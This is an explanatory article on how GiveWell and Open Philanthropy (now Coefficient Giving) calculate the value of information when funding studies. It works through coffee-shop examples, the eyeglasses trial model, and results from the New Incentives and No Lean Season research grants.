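# How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy Use the Value of Information in Grantmaking

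## What it means to fund a study for its information

Charitable funders mostly pay for things that help people directly, such as mosquito nets, vaccines or cash. They also fund trials, surveys and pilot projects, mainly to learn where later money should go. The value of information is the expected gain from making a later decision with better evidence rather than present evidence. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches programmes in global health and development and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones, estimates this gain numerically for many of its grants. Open Philanthropy, a funder that began inside GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, has mostly used qualitative arguments to make the case for learning.

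### When information is worth paying for

GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of someone who has five coffee shops near the office and plans to buy a coffee every day for a year. Trying all five at the start takes time and money, but it may well be worthwhile because the result will guide hundreds of purchases. The same person at a weekend conference in an unfamiliar city has no such reason to try all the coffee shops, unless they enjoy doing so, because the knowledge will be useless after the weekend.

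Suppose the drinker has only two shops to choose from. The usual one serves a cup worth $1 to the drinker beyond its price. The drinker has never tried the other, and estimates a 30% chance that its cup is worth $2 beyond its price and a 70% chance that it is worth 50 cents. An option's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a cup from the untried shop has an expected value of 0.3 × $2 + 0.7 × $0.50 = $0.95. On present evidence, the drinker should stay with the usual shop.

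Now suppose a friend tells the drinker, before the first purchase, whether the untried shop is good. If it is, the drinker switches and gets $2 a cup; if not, the drinker stays and gets $1. The average is 0.3 × $2 + 0.7 × $1 = $1.30 a cup, which is 30 cents more than the drinker would expect by choosing without that information. This difference is the expected value of perfect information, which is what it would be worth to remove all uncertainty before deciding, and so it is an upper limit on the value of any study. The limit is $75 over 250 cups and $1.20 over a four-cup weekend.

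Real studies are worth less than the limit because their results can be wrong. If a single tasting is right four times in five, the drinker has a 14% chance of switching to a bad shop and a 6% chance of passing up a good one. The tasting is then worth 17 cents a cup, or $42.50 over the year, and the drinker should do it if it costs less than that.

If the best the untried shop could offer were a 90-cent cup, however, the tasting would be worth nothing, because the drinker would stay with the usual shop whatever the tasting revealed. Likewise, information is worth something to a funder only if some possible result would change what the funder does. *Value of information*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, offers the rule of thumb that information is usually worth more where new evidence could easily shift a person's beliefs. This rule is right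 but incomplete, because a belief can shift a long way without changing the decision.

A study can be useful whether its result is good or bad. GiveWell is grateful even for disappointing results, because it can then move the money to something better. If a funder already supports a programme in full, only a bad result would change its funding.

Many grants pay for both information and direct benefit, meaning the good they do for the people they reach, apart from anything learned. GiveWell funded MiracleFeet, an organisation that treats children with clubfoot, to carry out its programme, and made a separate grant for intensive monitoring and evaluation. The treatment is the direct benefit, and the monitoring is meant to improve later decisions. In other grants, information is a key part of the case from the start, as when GiveWell funded a randomised controlled trial (RCT) of eyeglasses.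 An RCT assigns people or places by chance to receive a programme or not, and compares the results.

### Two funders with one origin

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007. In 2011 it opened GiveWell Labs, a division that could consider giving opportunities of any form in any sector, including those that did not meet GiveWell's strict criteria for top charities. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell, Good Ventures paid most of the division's running costs and funded most of the grants it identified.

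Early on, Good Ventures asked several major foundations to suggest projects it might help fund, and committed $1 million to one with the Gates Foundation, partly so that GiveWell staff could watch how established funders find and judge grants. Karnofsky (2013) wrote in *GiveWell Labs Update* that the staff found the projects hard to evaluate, both before and after. He said the case for such gifts rested largely on the partner foundation's opinion of them and on "the learning opportunities they present to us", though the value of those opportunities had not been calculated.

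The division became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy*. At first the new name was only a brand, and the staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. The legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets to a new company for $2.65 million, and 15 employees, including Karnofsky, moved to it. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the two groups had grown into different projects. GiveWell recommended charities backed by strong evidence to donors of all sizes. Open Philanthropy advised a few very large donors, chose causes it considered important, neglected and tractable, and was comfortable with more debatable judgements.

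Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives the main reason for the change, which is that the organisation now works with many donors after acting for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures. It and GiveWell still approach risk differently. In Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, contrasts GiveWell's safer grants with its own "hits-based" ones, meaning that it accepts many failures because it expects a few very large successes to outweigh them.

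Coefficient Giving still funds GiveWell's recommendations. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had committed a total of $4.5 billion to those recommendations for 2026 through 2028. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year. Sums of this size make GiveWell's research more valuable, because a study that improves a funding decision is worth more when the decision directs more money.

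### Units of value, multiples of cash and the funding bar

GiveWell compares programmes as different as vaccines and cash payments by measuring their benefits in units of value. One unit is the benefit of doubling one person's consumption of goods and services for a year, and GiveWell weights other benefits in the same units. In 2020 it set the weight of averting one death at 100, according to *How does research affect philanthropy?*, a set of slides by Brown, a GiveWell programme officer.

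GiveWell (2026) bases its benchmark for the good a dollar can do on the estimated cost of using cash to double the consumption of a person living on $2.15 a day (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices). The benchmark is about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or roughly $300 a unit. A programme at "10x" does ten times as much good per dollar, so it produces a unit for about $30. Using the 2020 weights, and ignoring every other benefit, a 10x programme would avert a death for about $3,000. GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally.

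Until November 2025, the benchmark was the charity GiveDirectly's unconditional cash transfer programme, and GiveWell wrote of multiples of "cash". New research then led GiveWell to rate that programme three to four times higher than before. Keeping it as the benchmark would have shrunk every other programme's multiple by the same factor. GiveWell instead defined the benchmark by the increase in consumption alone, leaving out effects on health, mortality and the wider local economy. The new benchmark has nearly the same value per dollar as the old one, so GiveWell treats an old "10x cash" and a new "10x" as comparable.

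Comparisons across years still need care because GiveWell has changed the weights it gives to outcomes. In 2019 it gave averting the death of a child under five a weight of 47, less than half the 2020 figure. The multiple for a programme that did little except save young children would have roughly doubled between those years, even if the programme's results had stayed the same. Coefficient Giving's multiples are on a different scale. Its "1,000x" means that a dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, which it estimates is about 4.5x in GiveWell's terms.

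The funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant at a given time. GiveWell's bar was 8x in November 2025 and has been 6x since May 2026. GiveWell (2026) sets the bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, so the bar falls when donations rise. It estimated that lowering the bar to 6x might allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it would not otherwise have made. Most programmes it funds are well above the bar, and GiveWell (2026) put the average for its 2025 grants at 16x.

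The value of a study depends heavily on the bar, because a result changes the funding decision when it moves the estimate across the bar. If GiveWell rates a programme at 7x, the programme would get nothing under the 8x bar, and a study that might raise the estimate to 9x could release money for it. Under the 6x bar, GiveWell would fund the programme anyway, so the study would be worth paying for mainly if it might push the estimate below 6x. Changing the bar can therefore add or remove most of a study's value, even if the programme and the evidence about it stay the same.

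GiveDirectly's case shows that a funder can change its estimate a lot after new evidence without changing its grants. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, a post on the EA Forum, estimated the value of knowing the charity's true cost-effectiveness when choosing among GiveWell's charities, and found it was very small. What happened in 2024 fits that finding. GiveWell multiplied its estimate by three or four, but even 4x is below its current funding bar. GiveDirectly (2024), which stood to gain from a change, reported that GiveWell's top charities and funding recommendations had stayed the same.

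GiveDirectly's cash programme is close enough to GiveWell's funding bar that an improved version could clear it. In November 2025 GiveWell granted GiveDirectly $4.6 million to pilot three variations: grants to local businesses before the cash arrives, transfers to the poorest young adults, and transfers combined with new footbridges connecting remote villages to markets. A good result could change where funding goes, a possibility missing from the calculation in the forum post.

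### How much GiveWell spends on learning

Published figures for this work differ because they cover different activities. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) gives a figure of around $10 million a year for new RCTs alone. Brown places that sum inside a much broader category, research and evaluation, which takes 10 to 20% of the funding GiveWell directs. He does not itemise the category, but evaluation would ordinarily include checks on programmes that are already running.

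GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* gives the most recent count. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to get information for future funding decisions. They cover research into whether programmes work, scoping (early investigation of promising programmes) and pilots of new variations. GiveWell had long made some grants of this kind, but the work has grown and become more systematic. The $39 million is equivalent to about 9% of the $418 million in grants that GiveWell approved between February 2025 and January 2026. That is just under the bottom of Brown's range, which is roughly what one would expect if his figure also includes monitoring of ordinary programmes.

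Both the $10 million and the $39 million probably understate what GiveWell now spends. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) lists at least five new RCTs, totalling $24.3 million. The largest grant, $8.8 million to Johns Hopkins University for work on diarrhoea, pays for delivering the programme as well as testing it, but the other four alone total $15.6 million. With the GiveDirectly pilots and the two biggest grants for pilots of in-line chlorination, a way of treating water, the total for eight grants is $41.3 million, more than for all 18 in GiveWell's count. At least one of the eight must therefore be missing from that count or only partly included. A plausible explanation is that GiveWell leaves out grants whose direct benefit is a large part of the case for them.

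In the same report, 5% of the money falls under "other research, scoping, and planning". That share is a poor guide to total research spending because GiveWell files most trials under the health problem or programme they concern. For instance, it files a $7.1 million trial of preventive malaria drugs in Malawi under malaria.

Money spent on studies could have gone to programmes instead. Brown and colleagues stress this high opportunity cost and treat the value of information as only one input to the decision to fund a study. In GiveWell's units, $10 million spent on programmes exactly at the 6x bar would produce about 200,000 units of value, which on the 2020 weights is as much good as averting some 2,000 deaths. If a year's new trials cost $10 million, they would have to add more value than that to later grants to be the better use of the money.

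## How GiveWell calculates what a study is worth

GiveWell treats a study as a grant like any other and works out how much good it does per dollar. Brown illustrates the method with a study that costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a positive update. If the update comes, GiveWell moves $10 million a year, for ten years, out of grants at 10x and into the programme at 11x. If it does not come, the money stays where it was and the study has gained nothing. The formula is:

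**Multiple for the study = chance of an update × money moved per year × discounted years × gain in multiple ÷ cost of the study**

GiveWell gives less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 4% a year, which matches Brown's totals, ten years of benefits count as 8.11 years. The result is 0.30 × $10 million × 8.11 × 1 ÷ $2 million, or about 12x.

The study is therefore a slightly better use of money than the 10x grants it competes with. A gain of one multiple is small, but it applies to $100 million, fifty times the cost of the study. If the chance of an update were below about 25%, the $2 million would do more good in ordinary grants.

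### The eyeglasses trial

GiveWell used a fuller version of this calculation in May 2024 for a trial of reading glasses. Hundreds of millions of people have presbyopia, the loss of near vision that comes with age, and no glasses to correct it. GiveWell estimated that glasses were worth 15x based on an earlier RCT in Bangladesh, reported in *The effect on income of providing near vision correction to workers* (Sehrin, Jin and colleagues, 2024), and 11x based on another earlier RCT among tea pickers in Assam, India.

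Both figures were above GiveWell's 10x bar at the time, but GiveWell did not trust them enough to spend heavily. *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision* (2024) gives the reasons. The workers in Bangladesh reported their own incomes and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers in Assam measured productivity, not income. Both trials chose workers who stood to gain most from better near vision, and the longer follow-up lasted eight months, although GiveWell assumes that a pair of glasses lasts two years. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the effect on income was 0% to 14%, which it translates into a range of 2x to 41x.

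The new trial, called EARN, is meant to narrow that range. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine is recruiting about 10,000 adults aged 35 to 65 in India and another 10,000 in Kenya, whatever their occupation. Half get free glasses at the start and half get them two years later. The researchers compare the two groups' household consumption and vision-related quality of life. They chose a sample large enough to detect a 3% rise in consumption, which is about the rise needed for glasses to reach 10x in Bangladesh. The trial costs $4.8 million, of which the Livelihood Impact Fund, another donor, pays $1 million.

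GiveWell expected the one-year follow-up to end in June 2027 and the two-year follow-up in June 2028, though it gave the second date only a 40% chance. It also forecast a 55% chance that the two-year effect on consumption would be at least 3%, and a 60% chance that the results would lead it to make at least $10 million in grants for glasses by June 2029. *The EARN Trial*, the trial team's page at the International Centre for Eye Health, lists the 12-month results as primary, so the main finding may arrive a year before the two-year effect that GiveWell forecast.

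### From guesses to 13x

In the spreadsheet for the grant, GiveWell does the calculation for three possible future bars: 8x, 10x and 12x. With a 10x bar, it assumes a 70% chance that it would fund glasses even without the trial, at $34.4 million a year for ten years. Its expected spending without the trial is therefore $24.1 million a year. A good result would raise that by $10.3 million, and a bad one would reduce it to zero.

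GiveWell assumes a 5% chance that the trial fails, for instance because too many participants drop out. If the trial doesn't fail, GiveWell expects a 70% chance of concluding that glasses are above the bar. Overall, this gives a 66.5% chance of concluding that glasses are above the bar and a 28.5% chance of concluding that they are below it.

GiveWell counts only the verdicts that would change its funding, so it multiplies the 66.5% by the 30% chance that it would not have funded glasses, and the 28.5% by the 70% chance that it would have. Each product is about 20%.

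| What GiveWell does after the trial | Chance | Money moved per year | Gain | Expected units of value over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money into glasses | 20% | $10.3 million | 11x instead of 10x | 55,942 |
| Moves money out of glasses | 20% | $24.1 million | 10x instead of 9x | 130,531 |
| Changes nothing | 60% | $0 | None | 0 |

The total is about 186,000 units for GiveWell's $3.8 million, or 15x with a 10x bar. The same calculation gives 14x with an 8x bar and 13x with a 12x bar. GiveWell weights the 8x bar at 15%, the 10x bar at 50% and the 12x bar at 35%, based on how much money it expected to raise, and gets an average of 14x.

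GiveWell then makes three adjustments. It subtracts 20% for the risk that the trial's results are misleading, and 10% for the chance that somebody else would have paid for the study within a few years. It adds 20% because other funders and researchers may also use the results. The net change of -10% brings the answer to 13x. The 20% allowance for misleading results is fairly modest. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, it amounts to assuming that one decision in ten will be wrong.

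GiveWell attributes 70% of the trial's value to directing money away from glasses. This share comes from its assumption that it would have a 70% chance of funding glasses without the trial, which it treats as already spending 70% of the full amount. A bad result would move that 70% away from glasses, and a good result would add the remaining 30%. The two results are equally likely and each gains one multiple per dollar moved, so their shares of the value depend only on how much money each one moves.

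That assumption seems to conflict with the grant page, where GiveWell writes that without the trial it would have made "relatively small grants" for glasses. If so, there would be little money to withdraw, and most of the trial's value would come from expanding the programme if it proved good.

### How far the answer can move

The result depends on the assumed gap of one multiple between glasses and the alternative. Halving that gap reduces the 13x to about 6x, which would have been well below the bar in 2024, while doubling it gives 25x.

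The gap may be too small. Before a study, the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the current estimate. If they averaged higher, the funder should already have raised its estimate. GiveWell's current estimate in the spreadsheet is 13x, the average of the figures for Bangladesh and Assam. But a 70% chance of 11x and a 30% chance of 9x average to only 10.4x. For the average to be 13x, a good result would have to put glasses at nearly 15x, and the trial's value with a 10x bar would double to about 31x before adjustments. Alternatively, GiveWell may never have fully believed the 13x estimate for a programme open to all occupations. In that case, the trial's value would stand, but the glasses would look less promising.

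GiveWell also assumes the trial's result is unrelated to whether it would have funded glasses anyway. This is reasonable if the funding decision would have depended on something like the level of donations. It is less reasonable if GiveWell would have kept learning about glasses from other studies, because it would then be more likely to fund them if they worked. Suppose that, without the trial, the chance of funding were 80% if glasses are above the bar and 47% if they are not, which still averages 70%. Each outcome that changes the decision would then have a 13% chance instead of 20%, and the 15x would fall to about 10x.

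The spreadsheet also lowers the estimate by counting the odds of funding without the trial twice, once in the chance of each outcome and again in the money moved. If GiveWell would not have funded glasses at all without the trial, a good trial result would move the whole $34.4 million a year, not 30% of it. Unless GiveWell meant the double counting as extra caution, its assumptions imply an estimate of about 29x for a 10x bar, twice what the spreadsheet gives.

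Less confidence in glasses can make the trial look more valuable, because most of its modelled value comes from stopping a bad programme. Lowering the chance of a good verdict from 70% to 55%, in line with GiveWell's forecast for a 3% effect, would raise the 15x to about 19x.

These changes are large and go in both directions, so the 13x estimate is weak evidence that the trial was better than a 10x grant. But the corrections that follow from GiveWell's own figures mostly raise the estimate, so the decision to fund the trial looks sounder than the estimate itself. Besides using the model, GiveWell argued that the trial was suited to resolving its specific doubts, and that other funders were less likely to pay for a trial large enough to detect such a small effect.

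### Adding direct benefit to learning

When a grant both helps people and produces information, GiveWell adds up the units of value from each and divides by the total cost. For the eyeglasses trial, it enters zero for direct benefit, even though the grant page lists free glasses for about 20,000 people as one reason for the grant. The Livelihood Impact Fund pays for the glasses separately, so GiveWell leaves their benefit out of the return on its own $3.8 million.

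Counting the direct benefit would make little difference. If screening people and giving them glasses cost $10 per person, $200,000 of spending would produce that benefit. At 13x, this would add less than 1x to the result.

GiveWell also paid for treatment when it funded MiracleFeet, a clubfoot charity. In January 2023 it recommended $5.2 million for work in the Philippines, Chad and Côte d'Ivoire, which it expected to reach about 10,000 children (GiveWell, 2023). It estimated the programme's cost-effectiveness at 8x, below the 10x bar, and justified the grant partly by what it would learn. One large uncertainty was the share of children who would have been treated anyway, which GiveWell guessed was 9%.

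Four months later it added $596,500 to survey clinics before MiracleFeet started or expanded its work, and again two to three years afterwards. In *MiracleFeet — Monitoring and Evaluation (May 2023)*, GiveWell put this second grant at about 14x. It thought the surveys were equally likely to raise its estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme was so close to the bar that even a modest change in the estimate could move it across.

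GiveWell wrote that the whole opportunity looked cost-effective once it counted the value of information. The arithmetic only partly supports this. The two grants, $5.2 million at 8x and $0.6 million at 14x, together come to about 9x, still under the bar. The rest of the case has to come from benefits GiveWell did not quantify, such as learning to work with a charity that has less evaluation experience and finding out whether other rare disabilities are similarly neglected.

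The first surveys surprised GiveWell. It had forecast a 50% chance that they would show treatment rates of 15% or less in the parts of the Philippines that MiracleFeet did not support, and an 80% chance of 5% or less in Chad and Côte d'Ivoire. It has marked both "No", so more children were probably already getting treatment than it had assumed, which would make MiracleFeet's work less cost-effective. GiveWell plans to consider renewing the grant in July 2027.

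### Simulating the whole range of uncertainty

For both grants, GiveWell chose a few possible results by hand and guessed the chance of each. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao, 2022) had proposed a more systematic method. It rebuilt GiveWell's estimates for GiveDirectly, the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, New Incentives and Helen Keller International, replacing single numbers with probability distributions.

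Their program randomly drew a possible true cost-effectiveness for each of the five charities, recorded the highest, and repeated this many times. The average of those highest values, *I* (for informed), is the good that a dollar would be expected to do if the funder knew the truth before giving. Without that knowledge, the funder can only choose the charity with the highest average, which was Helen Keller International. Its average value per dollar is *U* (for uninformed). The expected value of perfect information for each dollar given is *I* − *U*.

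A funder with a budget *M* that spends *C* on research has *M* − *C* left to give. The research is worth its cost only if (*M* − *C*) × *I* is at least *M* × *U*, where *I* and *U* are the good done per dollar with and without the research. The largest share of the budget worth spending is therefore 1 − *U*/*I*. In the simulation, perfect information raised the good done per dollar by about 13%, so the ceiling was 11.25% of the budget. For real, imperfect studies, the three recommend spending about a tenth of the ceiling, or roughly 1% of the budget, based on a rule of thumb from Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on decision analysis.

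GiveWell's information grants in 2025 came to about 9% of its grantmaking. This is far above the ceiling, but the ceiling applies only to choosing among five charities that GiveWell already knew well. Many of GiveWell's studies concern newer programmes, where there is more to learn. For one charity outside the five, the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, Nolan and colleagues found a ceiling of 17%, using a rough model that took three days to build. The relevant budget is also all the money that the research will guide, possibly over many years, rather than one year's grantmaking.

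The paper lists several flaws in its analysis. It lets the value of saving a child's life vary separately for each charity, which makes the charities differ more than they could in reality and probably makes the ceiling too high. It also uses worldwide averages where GiveWell decides country by country, which probably makes the ceiling too low, so the 11.25% is best read as a demonstration of the method.

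In December 2022, GiveWell gave the work an honourable mention and $5,000 in a contest for criticism of its estimates. But it doubted that full simulation was right for GiveWell, partly because outsiders would find the models harder to follow. A year later, it thanked the three authors in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It agreed that simulation could show which inputs most deserved more research, and planned to publish ranges for the important ones.

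GiveWell would still rank programmes by its single best guesses and discount weak evidence. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%. Such discounts mainly address the worry that programmes with noisy evidence look best by luck, and don't settle how much a funder should spend on research. In a later reply to an anonymous forum post, *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty*, GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen said that GiveWell had still not added ranges to its final estimates and did not plan to model the uncertainty in every input.

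### Waiting for the trial or funding glasses now

When GiveWell announced the eyeglasses trial, it said it wanted to learn more before putting significant funding into delivering glasses. Since then, it has gained money and lowered its bar to 6x. It planned to grant at least $500 million in 2026 (GiveWell, 2026) and expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2027, not counting malaria. *Seeing Clearly: Red-teaming GiveWell's Glasses Research*, a 2026 EA Forum post, asks whether it still makes sense to wait several years for the trial's results.

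On GiveWell's 2024 figures, if glasses are worth 13x and the alternative is worth 6x, spending $10 million on glasses a year sooner gains about 235,000 units of value. GiveWell expected less than that, roughly 180,000 units, from the entire trial before adjustments. Even the disappointing result in the table, 9x, would be above today's bar, so only a much worse result could now stop GiveWell from funding glasses.

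GiveWell has also relaxed its standard for programmes that raise incomes. Since 2025 it has set aside some money for those that would meet its bar if income gains counted twice as much as usual. If that rule still holds, a programme whose benefits are all income would need to reach only about 3x.

The case for waiting depends on how far the early trials can be trusted. Drew Burd, who had looked into the subject for a year, guessed in a comment on Gilbert (2024), *Reading glasses might be one of the best buys in global health*, that the gains came more from participants trying to please the researchers than from the glasses. The 2026 post cites a newer trial among sewing-machine operators, in which glasses raised productivity by 5.7%. The post estimates that this would raise wages by only 1.7%, but argues that GiveWell overlooks people who later buy replacement pairs, and that the two corrections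 roughly cancel out.

GiveWell could fund glasses now and still learn from the trial, which it has already paid for. It could start with moderate grants, then expand or end them when the results arrive. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required, the difficulty of withdrawing from a running programme, and, if glasses turn out to do little, the loss of what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

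Other organisations have not waited for the trial's results. Founders Pledge, which the trial team lists among the trial's funders, gave $4 million to deliver glasses to 2.5 million people in India and Nigeria, according to Vision Monday's *RestoringVision Is Awarded $4 Million Grant to Restore Sight* (2024). Evidence Action, a charity that runs large health programmes, is distributing 25,000 pairs in Uganda to compare two ways of delivering them. Vital Strategies is starting a campaign for easier access to glasses in Kenya, one of the trial's two countries, with backing from the Livelihood Impact Fund (Vital Strategies, 2025). If the campaign leads people in the comparison group to buy their own glasses, the trial will underestimate the effect of glasses.

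## What GiveWell's research grants found and changed

Results from the eyeglasses trial are not yet available, but several of GiveWell's older research grants have ended. Many were incubation grants, which GiveWell makes to help create future top charities, often by funding a young organisation's early work and then a trial of it.

### New Incentives before the final survey

New Incentives pays parents in northern Nigeria small sums when they bring infants to a clinic for routine vaccines. It had a different programme when GiveWell first supported it in 2014. According to New Incentives, it began with HIV prevention, found fewer HIV-positive pregnant women than it expected, and looked into paying women with risky pregnancies to give birth in health facilities. In 2016 it reviewed the evidence again and switched to vaccination. GiveWell's early funding therefore supported the team more than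 a particular programme, and GiveWell later considered the team's willingness to change course a strength.

The vaccination programme then grew from 10 clinics to 98 for a three-year RCT run by the research organisation IDinsight. Its first survey found that only a tenth of children aged one to two in two of the trial's states had all their vaccines. Only 5.5% of the parents who had not vaccinated a child cited medical fears. More than half gave reasons such as not knowing where or when to go, and small payments might help these parents.

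Halfway through, clinics in the programme were recording about twice as many vaccinations as before, while the comparison clinics had hardly changed. GiveWell thought the doubling could overstate the programme's effect, because the programme might have improved record-keeping or drawn in families from outside the clinics' areas. It guessed that the true effect was about 9 percentage points for the measles vaccine and 13 for the others. Measuring the effect required a household survey, so in August 2019 GiveWell recommended up to $2.1 million for IDinsight to conduct one.

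### What finishing the trial was worth

The model for this grant predates the eyeglasses spreadsheet and differs slightly from it. GiveWell assumed that if New Incentives proved better than the alternatives, it would move $15 million a year to the programme for ten years, or $121.6 million after discounting. It gave New Incentives a 27.5% chance of being worth about 5x, a 17.5% chance of 7.5x and a 5% chance of 10x. The remaining 50% chance was that the programme would fall below 5x and get nothing.

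The gain also depended on how much good the money could do elsewhere, so GiveWell considered four scenarios. If other charities offered 7.5x, only a 10x result would change where the money went. $121.6 million would save about 74,000 young children at 7.5x and about 99,000 at 10x. Multiplying the difference of nearly 25,000 by the 5% chance of a 10x result gives an expected gain of 1,236 lives.

| Value of the money elsewhere | Chance | Expected extra lives saved | Multiple for the survey | Share of the survey's value |
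|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5% | 21,633 | 69x | 31% |
| 5x | 25% | 6,799 | 22x | 49% |
| 7.5x | 55% | 1,236 | 4x | 20% |
| 10x | 15% | 0 | 0x | 0% |

The average of the multiples, weighted by their chances, is 11x. Almost a third of that comes from a scenario GiveWell considered 5% likely, where its best remaining option would be worth only 2x. Without that scenario, the average is about 8x. In the most likely scenario, the multiple is only 4x, and there were good reasons to expect that scenario. In November 2018, GiveWell had estimated that its three life-saving top charities could use another $137 million over three years at 6.4x to 8.8x.

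The model's cost of $3.9 million covers the final survey and a further grant to keep New Incentives running until GiveWell could decide. It leaves out everything GiveWell had already spent, because no decision in 2019 could recover that money. Excluding past spending is right for deciding whether to finish a trial, but it is little help in judging whether the whole project was a good idea. GiveWell (2019) expected the project to cost more than $10 million in all. With the same benefits, a cost of $10 million would give about 4x, slightly less than the 5x at which GiveWell then rated the vaccination programme, though part of the $10 million had also paid for vaccinating children.

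GiveWell's *IDinsight — Endline Evaluation of New Incentives RCT* (2020) also argues, outside its model, that stopping so late would have seriously harmed both partners and made it harder for GiveWell to find others. Like the exclusion of past costs, this argument favours finishing almost any trial that has got that far. A funder who expects to reason this way should be stricter about the first grants, while it can still withdraw without doing much harm.

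### The forecasts and the result

The household survey found that the programme had raised the share of children with the measles vaccine by 14 percentage points, the tuberculosis vaccine by 16 and the first dose of a five-in-one vaccine by 21. GiveWell's range for measles had run from 3 points to 13 in its optimistic case. New Incentives became a top charity in November 2020, with an estimated cost-effectiveness of 11x. By the time of Brown's slides, the trial had led to more than $100 million in further grants, and by June 2026 GiveWell put the total since 2020 at more than $140 million.

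In 2019 GiveWell forecast a 50% chance that New Incentives would be a top charity at 5x or better by November 2020, and only a 5% chance that it would be one at 10x or better. Nominally, it reached 10x. But the 2020 change in GiveWell's weights could by itself have raised a programme that mainly saves young children from 5x to about 10x, and it would have raised competing programmes too. The effect on vaccination is a better test of the forecast, and by that measure GiveWell was clearly too cautious.

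### What has held up since

GiveWell reviews some old grants in what it calls lookbacks, comparing what it expected with what it thinks happened. According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), the first $17 million for New Incentives as a top charity has averted or will avert about 7,900 deaths, compared with a forecast of 4,300. The cost-effectiveness estimate for the original three states rose from 11x to 25x, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to growth, the charity's own savings and the fall of the Nigerian currency, but has not worked out how much each contributed.

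If the $17 million would otherwise have gone to grants at 10x, moving it to a 25x programme gained as much as spending an extra $25 million at 10x. The gain from this one grant exceeded the whole project's cost of over $10 million. At the original 11x, the gain would have been worth only $1.7 million. The trial made the grant possible, but most of the gain came from a fall in costs that the trial didn't measure and GiveWell didn't foresee.

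GiveWell estimated the 7,900 deaths with a model, not from a new trial or a direct measurement of deaths, as its researcher Alex Cohen acknowledged in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). The first published lookback also mistakenly credited $120 million of grants with averting 27,000 deaths. GiveWell found the error twelve days after publication and, after a review, raised the figure to 45,000. It also stopped using the total as its headline because much of the money was still unspent.

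The evidence on delivery is mixed. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that 89% of infants stay in the programme for the third dose of the five-in-one vaccine, the same share as in the trial. But clinics run out of vaccines more often, the payments have lost about a quarter of their real value, and repeat enrolments, one form of fraud, rose from about 5% to 11%. GiveWell has also stopped assuming that the programme raises vaccination by 22 percentage points everywhere. GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2024) estimates an increase of 9 to 18 points.

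The lookback lists 21 forecasts from later New Incentives grants, on topics such as vaccine shortages and the size of the next grant. GiveWell counts eight as accurate, but a single forecast of 50% can't be right or wrong. A fairer test is to average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecasts score 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored if every answer had been 50%. The sample is small and the questions overlap, but GiveWell's models of what a study is worth depend on the same kind of probabilities.

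### No Lean Season

Poor farm labourers in northern Bangladesh have little work and face high food prices in the weeks before the main harvest. No Lean Season, an Evidence Action programme, offered them interest-free loans of about $12, enough for a bus fare and a few nights' lodging, so that one member of the household could look for work elsewhere. In trials in 2008 and 2014, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by 22 to 40 percentage points, from a base of about 35%. A 2013 trial failed, possibly because of political violence that year. GiveWell made the programme a top charity in November 2017, estimating that it was about 5x as cost-effective as cash transfers.

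By then a much larger trial was under way. The researchers randomly chose 40 of the 110 branches of a local microfinance organisation to offer loans in 2017, and 50 in 2018. Each chosen branch offered loans in a cluster of villages but not in one village in the middle, so that the researchers could see whether a surge of migrants helped or hurt the neighbours. The programme reached about 158,000 eligible households in 2017, up from about 16,000 the year before.

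*No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on migration, income or food consumption. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect on migration in the pilot districts at 4 percentage points in 2017, too small to distinguish from zero, and 12 points in 2018. The 2018 offers had no effect in the new districts.

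Mitchell and colleagues think the loan officers were reaching the wrong people. The microfinance organisation judged officers by how many loans they made, and people who already planned to travel were the easiest borrowers to find. In 2018, just over half of the households due to get an offer remembered one, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember. But the lender's records showed about 41% of eligible households migrating with a loan, as they had in the first pilot. Without a comparison group, Evidence Action and GiveWell would probably have read those records as a success.

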